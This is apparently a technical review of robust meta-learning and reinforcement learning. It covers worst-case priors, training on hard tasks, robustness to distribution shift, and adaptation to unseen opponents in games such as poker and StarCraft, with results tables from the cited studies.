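as long as there are finitely many environments, states, actions and rounds, the reward function is known, and the policy may randomise. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, prove a corresponding result for the regret when states and actions are continuous. It requires the regret to be bounded and to vary continuously over a compact set of environments.

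Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly work with regret because nature could otherwise choose an environment in which every policy earns nothing. The order of play still makes no difference when regret is measured against a player who knows the environment. It does matter when regret is measured against a player who knows only the prior, because a policy player who moves second also knows the prior and can reduce this regret to zero. A policy player who moves first generally cannot, if at least two of the environments have no optimal policy in common.

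TR-MAML is closely related to the gradient method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Its task weights act as a prior, but it increases them on tasks with high loss, while the gradient method increases the prior on environments with high regret. If a task is impossible, TR-MAML would concentrate on it, but the regret-based method would give it no extra weight because no policy could do better.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the worst prior is the uniform one, for any number of rounds. Every type allows a best response that earns 0.4 a round, so minimising return and maximising regret lead to the same prior. Take any prior (a, b, c) over rock-lovers, paper-lovers and scissors-lovers. Relabelling the moves in a cycle turns it into (c, a, b) or (b, c, a). The game and the three types look the same after relabelling, so U* has the same value for all three priors. Their average is (1/3, 1/3,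 1/3), and convexity gives

U*(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) ≤ [U*(a, b, c) + U*(c, a, b) + U*(b, c, a)] / 3 = U*(a, b, c)

No prior therefore has a lower value than the uniform prior. For a single round, the uniform prior has a value of 0, compared with 0.34 for the 90/5/5 prior.

A policy that is Bayes-optimal under the worst prior can still be unsafe. In a single round against the uniform prior, every move earns 0 on average, so always playing paper is Bayes-optimal, as is choosing moves uniformly at random, which is the minimax policy. In longer matches, a learner with the uniform prior that breaks ties at random earns the same average against all three types.

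That guarantee covers only mixtures of the three types. An opponent who knows the prior can predict the learner's move in two of every three rounds and win them. In the remaining round, the learner has seen the three moves equally often, so its move is unpredictable.

For two slot machines with unknown winning chances, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst prior treats the machines alike but puts slightly more weight than a uniform prior on very high and very low chances. In a second experiment, they calculated policies for each of five sets of 16 random environments, and the minimax policies had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best responses to a uniform prior. In a third experiment, they could only approximate the solution for an infinite set of environments, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 time steps. Over six priors, the approximate minimax policy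 was the most robust of the three they compared, although no theorem guarantees this. None of the experiments had an opponent that reacts to the learner.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

A worst prior still covers only the environments on the designer's list. Grau-Moya and colleagues distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent treats the two alike, because it acts on its prior even if that prior is little more than a guess. An ambiguity-averse agent keeps a set Δ of several priors and judges each action by the worst of them:

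value(a) = min over p in Δ of (expected reward of a under p)

If Δ contains every prior over the three rock-paper-scissors types, each move has a value of −0.4, and the agent finds uniform play only if it also evaluates random mixtures of moves.

Grau-Moya and colleagues obtain ambiguity aversion by changing the meta-training, without writing down a set of priors:

1. Train a group of agents separately on familiar tasks. They learn to agree on these tasks, but their estimates differ on unfamiliar ones.
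2. Freeze the group and train another agent that receives the average and the spread of the group's estimates. It practises on the familiar tasks and on some that are new to the group.
3. Test this second agent on tasks that neither it nor the group has met.

In the main experiments, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles and received a reward based on the colour of the marble it drew. The group of 20 agents trained with green (+1), red (−1) and white (0) marbles. The second agent also trained with blue marbles, and yellow marbles appeared only in the test. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the group's estimates differed. The second agent tended to avoid urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost it a point in training, and to choose them if blue marbles had earned it a reward. The pattern was the same in a test where the agent moved around a grid and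 could pick up grey marbles.

The agent therefore learns whatever response to novelty was rewarded in training, which need not be caution. For a competitive game, a designer could replace the blue marbles with opponents who punish attempts to exploit them. The agent might then learn to fall back on equilibrium play whenever the group's estimates disagree. However, Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test the method with opponents. It also detects only unfamiliar behaviour, so it would miss an adversary who starts by imitating a rock-lover until that adversary changed its play.

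### Unknown adversaries in a team

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) consider a team that shares one reward and in which an attacker may control one member. Most earlier methods prepare the team for an attacker who wants to minimise the team's reward. This prior is narrow because an attacker may have a different goal, and a broken robot has no goal at all. Kazari and Dán instead allow a continuum of types, from 0 for a loyal team member to 1 for the most destructive attacker.

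No team can train against infinitely many types, so they group attackers by severity. Let V_max be the average return of an undisturbed team that follows a fixed reference policy. V is its return when the attacker controls one member, and V_min is its return under the worst possible attack on that member. The severity is

η = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

If the team's return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, an attacker that reduces it to 7 has a severity of 0.375. If severity is divided into four equal levels, this attacker is in level 2.

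BATPAL trains one attacker for each severity level to do as much damage as it can to the current team, while keeping its severity against the reference policy within that level's range. A recurrent belief network learns to estimate which member the attacker controls and how severe the attack is, and the team's policy uses these estimates as input. Training gives all types the same prior probability, so attacks are much more common in training than in most real uses. This wrong prior seems to do little harm. Without an attack, BATPAL won 98% of the time in a StarCraft II battle with five team members, compared with 96% for ordinary training.

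Kazari and Dán prove that a team trained for level k of K has a regret of at most

k(V_max − V_min)/K

against any attacker in that level, if the state of the game is fully visible. In the example, the limit is 2 for the mildest of four levels and 8 for the most severe. Training only against the worst attacker would give a limit of 8 for all of them. The result applies to a team that knows the level and the compromised member in advance, whereas BATPAL has to infer both.

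The main comparison included three attackers that none of the methods had been trained against. The first minimises the team's reward. The second and third also try to look normal, the third more so. The table gives the percentage of wins in the five-member battle. EIR-MAPPO also keeps beliefs about which member is compromised, but trains only against the worst case. RAP trains against a population of attackers, and Gen-Maxmin trains against attackers of adjustable strength. The last column shows the results for a team that knew its attacker and had trained against it.

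| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Ordinary training | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises reward | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Partly disguised | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
| More disguised | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |

BATPAL also did better than the other four methods against all three attackers in each of the three other environments, so it came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its margin was often smaller in these environments. In a StarCraft battle with ten team members, for example, it won 82% of games against the partly disguised attacker, compared with 78% for RAP. Every attacker keeps the same type for a whole episode, so the tests do not include one that cooperates until the team trusts it and then attacks.

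The belief network accounts for much of the gain in the five-member battle. Without it, BATPAL's win rate fell from 72% to 33% against the first attacker and from 52% to 30% against the second. Giving the policy the attacker's true type instead of an estimate also reduced the win rates, to 34% and 42%. Kazari and Dán explain that the type indicates only how severe an attack is, and a new attacker can behave quite differently from the training attacker of the same severity. A policy that has always been given the true type has probably also had less practice choosing actions that work against several possible types. In a simpler navigation task, the true type helped against the second attacker but not against the first.

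The choice of training attackers also mattered. Kazari and Dán replaced the severity levels with four fixed attackers, each with a different trade-off between doing damage and looking normal. In the five-member battle, the team then won 42% of games against the first new attacker and 14% against the second.

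## Does robust meta-learning carry over to single-agent reinforcement learning?

Training for hard tasks also works in reinforcement learning, where the learner gets rewards instead of labels. In tests with simulated robots, it usually improves results on the hardest tasks, and some methods also help with tasks outside the training range. But the learner has to act to find out which task it faces, and a designer can only measure how hard a task is by letting the learner try it. The tasks in these tests also stay the same while the learner adapts.

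### Collecting the support set

A few-shot classifier is given its support set, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions determine what data it gets. In one test by Ajay and colleagues, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a hidden target. If it searches in the wrong area, it earns 0 in every episode. Its history is then the same for every target it has failed to reach, so a recurrent meta-policy cannot tell these targets apart, and MAML's gradient step has no reward to learn from. Robust training therefore has to improve exploration. Ajay and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where robust training encourages a policy to act more cautiously.

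Returns are also harder to compare between tasks than classification losses. A robot that has to run fast may get a lower return than one that has to run slowly, even if both perform as well as possible. Regret accounts for such differences, but calculating it requires the best possible return on each task, which is usually unknown.

### Nine meta-policies for nine amounts of shift

Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, aims for low regret over an uncertainty set, which contains every task distribution p′ within a distance ε of the training distribution:

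minimise over π: max over p′ of (average regret of π on tasks from p′), subject to KL(p_train ‖ p′) ≤ ε

A meta-policy trained with a small ε adapts quickly to familiar tasks but may fail on new ones, while a large ε makes it prepare for so many tasks that it adapts slowly. A designer rarely knows in advance how far the tasks will shift, so DiAMetR trains nine meta-policies with evenly spaced values of ε, from 0 to 0.8 for out-of-support shifts and from 0 to 0.4 for in-support shifts.

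DiAMetR only has to reweight the training tasks for in-support shifts, much as TR-MAML does, but it has to generate new tasks for out-of-support shifts. An encoder network compresses a record of play on a training task into a few numbers, z, and a decoder turns z into a reward function or a rule for how the environment changes. The training tasks correspond to a standard normal distribution of z, and changing its mean and spread produces tasks that did not occur in training. In the robot example, larger values of ε place more of the generated targets outside the circle that contained all the training targets.

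For each ε above 0, training repeats three updates:

1. Train the meta-policy, a recurrent network like the one in RL², on generated tasks.
2. Shift the generator towards tasks on which the meta-policy earns little.
3. Raise the penalty on the KL divergence if it exceeds ε, and lower it otherwise.

The second update uses return instead of regret, so it does not require knowing the best possible return on each task. The two measures rank tasks in the same order if the best possible return is the same for every task.

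The generator also depends on what its designers knew about the tasks. The reward decoder assumes that each task rewards a single location, and the environment decoder assumes that tasks differ by a constant push, such as wind. With a more general decoder, DiAMetR did worse on shifted tasks.

### Too little robustness and too much

Preparing for either too much or too little shift hurts performance. Ajay and colleagues prove this for a simple problem in which the learner searches for a hidden goal and, after finding it, returns there in every later episode. They define regret as the average number of episodes the search takes, which is 1 divided by the probability that a search episode ends at the goal.

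Most training goals lie in a familiar region. Let s be the share of goals outside this region in use, and s′ the share that the learner has prepared for. For the hardest shift of a given size, the extra regret from preparing for s′ instead of s is

(c + 1/c − 2) · √(s(1 − s) · N₀ · N₁), where c² = [s/(1 − s)] / [s′/(1 − s′)]

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of locations inside and outside the familiar region, and c² is the ratio of the true odds of an outside goal to the odds the learner prepared for. Replacing c with 1/c doesn't change the result, so overestimating the odds by some factor is as harmful as underestimating them by the same factor.

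Suppose there are 100 locations, 10 of them familiar, and that 1% of the goals in training and 20% in use lie outside the familiar region. The formula gives these results:

| Share of outside goals prepared for | Average regret |
|---|---|
| 1% (no robustness) | 88 |
| 5.9% | 56 |
| 20% (correct) | 50 |
| 50% | 56 |
| 90% (every location equally likely) | 100 |

In this example, preparing for every location equally is worse than not preparing for a shift. But if training never included an outside goal, a non-robust learner would never search there and would have infinite regret. Training several meta-policies limits the loss because one of them will have prepared for roughly the right shift, though the learner still has to find out which one.

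### Using 250 meta-episodes to choose

DiAMetR treats this choice as a slot-machine problem, with one machine for each of nine meta-policies. Each pull runs one meta-policy for a meta-episode, which is one or two episodes on a single new task. Thompson sampling gradually favors the meta-policies that collect the most reward. After 250 meta-episodes, the chosen meta-policy can adapt to each further task within one meta-episode.

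Ajay and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. The table shows the out-of-support tests, with distances and wind speeds in the simulators' own units.

| Environment | What varies | Training range | Most distant test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant navigation | Distance to a hidden target | 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.7 |
| Wind navigation | Wind speed | 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Object localization | Distance from a robot arm to a hidden object | 0 to 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.2 |
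| Block push | Distance to where a block must go | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

The comparison included RL² and two related methods: VariBAD, which gives its policy an approximate posterior over tasks, and HyperX, which encourages the learner to visit unfamiliar states during training. All three received 250 meta-episodes of extra training on the new tasks, to match the number DiAMetR used for its selection. DiAMetR matched or beat them on the training tasks and did better on the shifted ones. As the shift grew, DiAMetR's performance fell but its lead widened. Each result comes from four runs.

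The ten iterations of extra training barely changed the other methods, which had originally trained for 1,500 iterations. DiAMetR's main practical advantage is that choosing among trained meta-policies takes much less data than retraining one. In a simpler navigation test, the selection took 30,000 time steps, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needed more than a million to solve the new tasks.

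When the robot earned a reward only at the target, choosing ε during use also worked better than fixing a middle or large value in advance. A fixed middle value did about as well when the reward depended on the robot's distance from the target at every step.

Ajay and colleagues assume that the shift is "unknown but fixed", and their selection of a meta-policy depends on this assumption. If the tasks changed later, the old results would delay a switch to a better meta-policy, just as old observations slow a Bayesian learner whose opponent changes type. An adversary who controlled the tasks, as an opponent does in a game, could offer nearby targets during selection and distant ones afterwards.

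### Training on the worst tail

A designer can also train a single meta-policy for the hardest tasks in the original distribution. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) maximise the average return over the worst fraction of tasks, which is the reinforcement learning version of tail risk.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, with only one task, the tail consists of the worst episodes, and this causes a problem for most modern algorithms. They reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return, from the return of each episode. When training uses all episodes, the baseline does not change the average gradient. With p(e) for the probability of episode e,

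Σ p(e) ∇log p(e) = ∇ Σ p(e) = ∇1 = 0

so the baseline is multiplied by zero. If the sum includes only the worst episodes, it is generally not zero, because a change of policy also changes how likely those episodes are. Any baseline other than the return at the edge of the tail then biases the gradient, which can even point in the opposite direction.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias does not arise in meta-reinforcement learning when the tail consists of tasks. The policy cannot change how often a task occurs, and training uses all the episodes from each task in the tail, including the good ones. The sum is therefore zero within each task, so any baseline works.

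The proof assumes that the tail tasks are known. In the experiments, the direct version of the method, CVaR-ML, scored each task on a single meta-episode, so a task could enter the tail through bad luck. CVaR-ML also discards most of its data. With a 5% tail, it trains on one task in 20.

A second method, RoML, avoids this waste by sampling hard tasks more often and training on every task it samples. It describes the task distribution with a few adjustable parameters. After each batch, it refits these parameters to the tasks with the lowest returns, typically the worst 20%. RoML uses importance weights to correct for the changed sampling, so it can still estimate where the tail of the original distribution begins.

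In one test, an agent could reach a target by a short path across a slippery bridge or by a longer, safer path. Rain made the bridge more slippery in some tasks than in others. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off. RoML and CVaR-ML, which trained for the worst 1% of tasks, took the longer path. Robustness meant caution here because the main danger was falling, whereas in Ajay and colleagues' tests the main danger was searching too small an area.

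Greenberg and colleagues then added RoML to VariBAD in 12 robot-control tests and to PEARL in six. PEARL is a meta-learner that infers a compact description of the task from its experience. RoML raised the average return in the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons, although some of the gains were negligible. The table shows some of the VariBAD results.

| Test | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
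| HalfCheetah, target speed varies | −202 | −184 |
| HalfCheetah, mass varies | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| HalfCheetah, mass, head size and damping vary | 835 | 935 |
| Humanoid, mass varies | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant, target location varies | −500 | −454 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping vary | 1,365 | 1,368 |

The average over all tasks rose in only five of the 18 comparisons. CVaR-ML failed in all the HalfCheetah tests, scoring 38, for example, when the mass varied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its batches were effectively too small, and the noise in judging tasks by one meta-episode may have contributed.

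RoML requires control over the training tasks and a suitable family of distributions to sample them from. If the distributions in that family each have a single peak, RoML cannot concentrate on two separate groups of hard tasks at once. It also cannot generate tasks that the family does not cover.

### Learning how the environment works

When tasks share the same physics and differ only in their rewards, a learner can reuse a model of the physics. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train such a model M on the tasks where relying on it does the most harm. With ψ for the numbers that define a reward function, their method, AdMRL, solves

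minimise over M: max over ψ of [best return on ψ − return on ψ of the policy that is best according to M]

For each task, AdMRL trains a policy inside the model and tests it in the real environment. It then continues training with real data until the policy is nearly optimal. The gap in performance between the two policies measures how much the model's errors hurt the first one. AdMRL then changes the task parameters ψ in the direction that would increase this gap, so that the next task exposes more of the model's errors.

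AdMRL trained on 10 or 20 tasks and used at most 0.8 million samples, compared with 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML. Lin and colleagues found that it adapted better than both, even before collecting any data on a new task. But AdMRL avoids the exploration problem because it receives the reward function of each new task, while PEARL and MAML have to learn about the task from experience.

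A fairer comparison is between AdMRL and the same model-based method trained on randomly chosen tasks. In one test, a four-legged robot had to match target velocities. Both velocity components were between −3 and 3 in training, while the test velocities were on the edge of a square from −5 to 5. AdMRL's largest gap from the best possible return was much smaller than that of the versions trained on random tasks, and its model predicted the robot's movements more accurately. The hardest training tasks were at the edge of the training range, close to the test velocities, which probably helped.

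*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) also adapts a model but does not give the learner the reward function. The model predicts the next state and the reward, and it takes a short list of numbers, called the context, as an extra input. On a new task, gradient descent adjusts the context until the predictions fit the first few observations. The policy also receives the context, so it can adapt immediately to a familiar kind of task.

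An unfamiliar task may produce a context that the policy has never seen. The learner then takes states from its old training tasks, chooses new actions in them, and uses the adapted model to predict the next states and rewards. Further training on this artificial experience adapts the policy to the new task. Each prediction covers only one time step, so errors do not build up. Mendonca and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier meta-learners on out-of-distribution tasks. It needs no advance estimate of the shift, but the new task has to last long enough for the learner to fit the model and retrain the policy.

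### Choosing better training tasks

Recent work has concentrated on choosing the right training tasks at low cost. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, study a fixed list of tasks and tell the policy which one it faces, so their method, DRATS, is not meta-learning. It measures how far the return on each task falls short of a reference, scales the gap gᵢ to lie between 0 and 1, and moves the sampling probabilities towards

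pᵢ = exp(η gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η gⱼ)

With η = 2 and gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the three tasks would get 14%, 17% and 69% of the sampling. A larger η would give the third task a larger share.

In a test with six simulated robots, DRATS was the only method that learned to control both Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest. It gave Ant 40% to 70% of the sampling for the first 50 million time steps, while the other methods gave it about 30% and made no progress on it. DRATS also had the highest average return on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, mainly because it did better on the hardest ones. Sampling hard tasks more often was more data-efficient than sampling all tasks equally and giving the hard ones more weight.

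DRATS usually takes the highest return seen so far as its reference. If the agent is stuck on a task, this reference can be far too low, so the task looks almost solved. For the robot-arm tasks, Corrado and colleagues avoided this by using the highest conceivable return as the reference until the agent succeeded more than half the time. They also prove that the largest average gap over T rounds approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that the policy learns well enough against any sequence of task mixtures, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

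When tasks vary continuously, predictive sampling can estimate their difficulty without running them. Wang and colleagues added it to MAML in several robot-control tests. In every test, it improved returns in the worst 10% of tasks by more than 20% over ordinary training, but its effect on average returns varied. In one test, measuring difficulty directly added 35% to the running time, an increase that predictive sampling avoided.

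As in the sinusoid test, predictive sampling becomes unreliable with a large set of candidates. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that performance collapsed in a walking test when the candidate set was eight times as large as the training batch. If difficulty has a single peak, the highest-scoring tasks from a very large set all lie close to it. Their method, PDTS, adds a reward for choosing tasks that differ from one another:

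score of a batch = sum of predicted losses + γ · sum of squared distances between its tasks

This allowed Qu and colleagues to use candidate sets 64 times the size of the batch. They compared PDTS with predictive sampling and RoML, using PEARL as the meta-learner for all three. The table gives the average return in the worst 5% of tasks.

| HalfCheetah test | PEARL alone | RoML | Predictive sampling | PDTS |
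|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping vary | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Mass varies | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

PDTS improves on PEARL alone by 17% in the first test and 16% in the second. The results for PEARL and RoML are close to those of Greenberg and colleagues, who reported 1,115 for PEARL and 1,186 for RoML in the test with varying mass. The choice of meta-learner also matters, since RoML with VariBAD reached 1,259 in that test.

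There is less evidence for tasks outside the training range. In a simulated moon landing, engine strength ranged from 4 to 20 in training, and the tests included strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. PDTS lost the least performance on these new tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that every method they tested struggled with the hardest ones. The lander also used a single policy and did not adapt it to each engine. None of the comparisons by Greenberg, Wang, Qu, Corrado and their colleagues includes DiAMetR, so it is unclear whether choosing among several meta-policies at test time would still help a learner trained on better-chosen tasks.

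## Do agents trained against a varied pool adapt to opponents they have not met?

Opponents seldom vary along a measurable scale, as target position and wind strength do in single-agent tests, so researchers usually train an agent against a varied pool and test it against policies they kept out of the pool. Some of these agents earn more from unfamiliar poker opponents than equilibrium play would, largely because they use a record of earlier hands. But most of those opponents were variants of styles in the pool. In a cooperative cooking game with partners of a different kind from those in training, similar methods did about as well as choosing actions at random.

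### Adapting from a record of past play

RL² stores what it has learned about an opponent in the internal state of a recurrent network. A transformer instead receives the sequence of past moves and results. For each decision, it gives every past event an attention score that depends on the current situation, and events with higher scores influence its action more. In rock-paper-scissors, equal attention to all past rounds would produce the opponent's move frequencies, which are enough to recognise an opponent that favours rock. To predict the program that plays the moves in rotation, the transformer would have to attend to what the opponent played after making the same move earlier.

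An early method of this kind learned entirely from recorded games. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, built it in three stages and called it TAO:

1. An encoder learns to turn an opponent's play into a list of numbers. Games by the same opponent should produce similar numbers and games by different opponents dissimilar ones. The numbers must also help a second network predict the opponent's moves in another game.
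2. A decoder learns to choose actions, given the learner's own recent play and fragments of several games by the opponent. It copies recorded games in which a policy close to the best response played that opponent.
3. In use, the weights stay fixed. TAO keeps the opponent's latest games in a window and passes fragments of them to the encoder.

Jing and colleagues tested TAO in a simple soccer game and in a game with moving particles. They used five opponent policies for training and three others for testing. Over 2,500 test episodes, the opponent switched policy every 50 episodes without notice. The table gives average returns. MeLIBA is the belief-based method tested earlier in Chicken and the coin game, here retrained on recorded data. Prompt-DT receives examples of the learner's own play but none of the opponent's.

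| Method | Soccer, seen opponents | Soccer, unseen | Particles, seen | Particles, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 72.4 | 48.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

The opponents differ in strength, so TAO's slightly higher returns against unseen ones don't mean that it handled them better. Comparing methods is more informative. Prompt-DT came close to TAO against familiar soccer opponents but fell well behind against new ones, so a record of the opponent's play seems to matter most when the opponent is unfamiliar. When the researchers divided the same eight policies differently, TAO again had the highest returns against the unseen ones in both games.

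The window also helps when the opponent changes. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed opponent needs many rounds of new observations to outweigh the old ones, whereas TAO discards the old ones. But the window includes what the opponent observed, which in poker would mean its private cards. Jing and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that TAO behaves like Thompson sampling and eventually identifies its opponent, but the proof covers only opponents from the training set.

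### A language model with written reflections

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to adapt over three games against the same opponent. After each game, the model writes a reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next game. All earlier reflections stay in its prompt and serve as its memory. The opponent keeps the same strategy throughout, but the model is not told which strategy it is.

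A win scores 10, a draw 0 and a loss −10, apart from small penalties for invalid moves and long answers. MAGE rewards the change in score from one game to the next. With Rₙ for the score in game n, the rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so the agent can afford to lose two games if they teach it how to win the third. In practice, training discounts later games by a factor of 0.6, so early results still count. Ignoring discounts within a game, the moves in the first game receive a credit of

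0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃

For tic-tac-toe, half of the training opponents used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. The others played at random or followed preferred patterns. Mediocre play against a random player may score higher than excellent play against a search player, so comparing the two would reward the wrong moves. MAGE therefore compares each match only with matches against the same type of opponent. When Yang and colleagues compared matches across types instead, the success rate against the search player fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

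They also trained MAGE on Kuhn poker, a three-card game with one betting round, against conservative, aggressive and intermediate opponents. The table gives success rates in the last game against familiar opponents (for tic-tac-toe, the search player).

| Method | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| LAMER (meta-learning that rewards the score in every game) | 60.2% | 59.4% |
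| GiGPO (reinforcement learning without meta-learning) | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| Reflexion (written reflections without training) | 24.2% | 64.8% |

Meta-learning clearly helped in tic-tac-toe, but MAGE's lead over LAMER is less certain. All these rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 matches per method. With that many matches, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 7-point lead could be due to chance. In Kuhn poker, MAGE only equalled GiGPO. Yang and colleagues describe 65.6% as the theoretical maximum, and even the untrained model with reflections came within one match of it, so this test could hardly distinguish the methods.

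Neither of the unseen opponents in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker had an unfamiliar weakness for MAGE to discover. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent was a stronger version of the search player. MAGE drew 81.2% of its first games against it and 100% of its last, but a player who makes no mistakes can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent. In Kuhn poker, the opponent played close to an equilibrium strategy, which leaves almost nothing to exploit, and MAGE succeeded in 50.8% of games.

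The rise in draws may also overstate how much MAGE learned during a match, because Yang and colleagues' main measure is the chance of succeeding at least once in the first k games, which cannot fall as k grows. Better evidence for the value of a varied pool comes from a comparison with an agent trained only against the search player. That agent did slightly better than MAGE against the search player, but took more games to reach a 100% rate against the stronger version.

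### Poker players with fixed flaws

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) mainly tests an agent against opponents with unfamiliar weaknesses. The games are Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent has separate inputs for its cards, the betting in the current hand and a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. One transformer summarises each earlier hand, and a second combines the summaries.

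Training opponents came from three sources:

- a league of the strongest earlier versions of the agent
- a wider collection of earlier versions, some of which may have had weaknesses
- handmade players with obvious flaws, such as a "maniac" who almost always raises and a "calling station" who always calls

Murgoci and colleagues measured how much the record contributes by testing the same trained network with the record blanked out. The table shows average winnings per hand against handmade players, in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last column shows the average of the most any policy could win from each player.

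| Opponents | With record | Without record | Equilibrium play | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 8 seen | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 unseen | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, 7 seen | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, 7 unseen | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, the record doubles the agent's winnings, and with the record blanked the agent does no better than equilibrium play against unseen opponents. The record probably accounts for most of the gain, because an agent that never had one, and trained only in the league, also won just 0.5 a hand from the seen Leduc players. This second comparison is needed because blanking an input might itself harm a network that has learned to rely on it.

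In Leduc poker, the agent won slightly more from unseen players than from seen ones, but the unseen players were easier to exploit. It won 72% of the maximum possible amount from seen players and 60% from unseen ones. In Kuhn poker, this share fell from 94% to about half. Some of the agent's skill at exploiting familiar opponents therefore did not carry over to new ones.

Most of the unseen players also closely resembled the seen ones. The maniac in training raised 95% of the time, and two of the unseen Leduc players raised 75% and 60% of the time. Another unseen player differed more, usually checking with a pair and raising without one, the reverse of normal betting. Murgoci and colleagues report that the agent with the record did better against every opponent than the versions without it.

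In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) used Leduc opponents with subtler flaws. They made each opponent by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy towards a habit, such as calling too often, with some random noise. Decisions in which the equilibrium always takes the same action stayed unchanged. They trained on 50 such opponents and tested on 12 others, made in the same way from six habits at two strengths each.

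StratFormer's transformer receives running frequencies of the opponent's folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. In the first phase of training, the agent follows the equilibrium strategy while the transformer learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second phase, the policy learns from two models at once:

policy loss = λ · (mismatch with equilibrium play) + (1 − λ) · (mismatch with the best response)

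λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.4)

where ε is the exploitability of the training opponent in big blinds per hand. For ε = 0.2, λ is 0.175. Once ε reaches 0.4, λ is zero and the policy learns only from the best response. The schedule makes the agent stay closer to equilibrium play when an opponent offers little to win.

Caen and colleagues compared StratFormer with the equilibrium strategy on identical deals. Some of the results, in big blinds per hand, were as follows.

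| Test opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Maniac, strong | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Passive, strong | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Calls too often, strong | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Calls too often, moderate | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.00 | −0.050 |

StratFormer gained against 8 of the 12 test opponents, and its average gain over all 12 was 0.106. Most of this came from one opponent, the strong maniac, without which the average gain is 0.041. Best responses would have gained about 0.46, so StratFormer achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain.

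StratFormer's largest loss was to a player with a moderate tendency to call too much. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too often against an opponent who rarely folds. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause, because training included excessive calling, and this player's tendency was well within the range of strengths covered. They conclude that predicting an opponent accurately isn't enough if the policy hasn't learned the right reply.

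### Evolving programs against a growing pool

A varied pool can also help a player that does not adapt during a match. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to improve programs for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. The models repeatedly rewrite the most successful programs, and simulated games determine which versions are kept. The method, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the opponent pool and doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against.

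The researchers tested the final programs against five opponents from the original pool and five unseen ones. All three methods in the table ran for 400 iterations, with three runs for each language model.

| Method | DeepSeek, seen | DeepSeek, unseen | Gemini, seen | Gemini, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% | 45.2% | 26.2% |

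With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's programs won slightly more games than FAMOU's against seen opponents, but only a little over half as many as FAMOU's against unseen ones. The drop probably isn't because the unseen opponents were stronger, since Li and colleagues rate them about as strong as the seen ones or weaker. A high win rate against the pool is therefore a poor guide to performance outside it.

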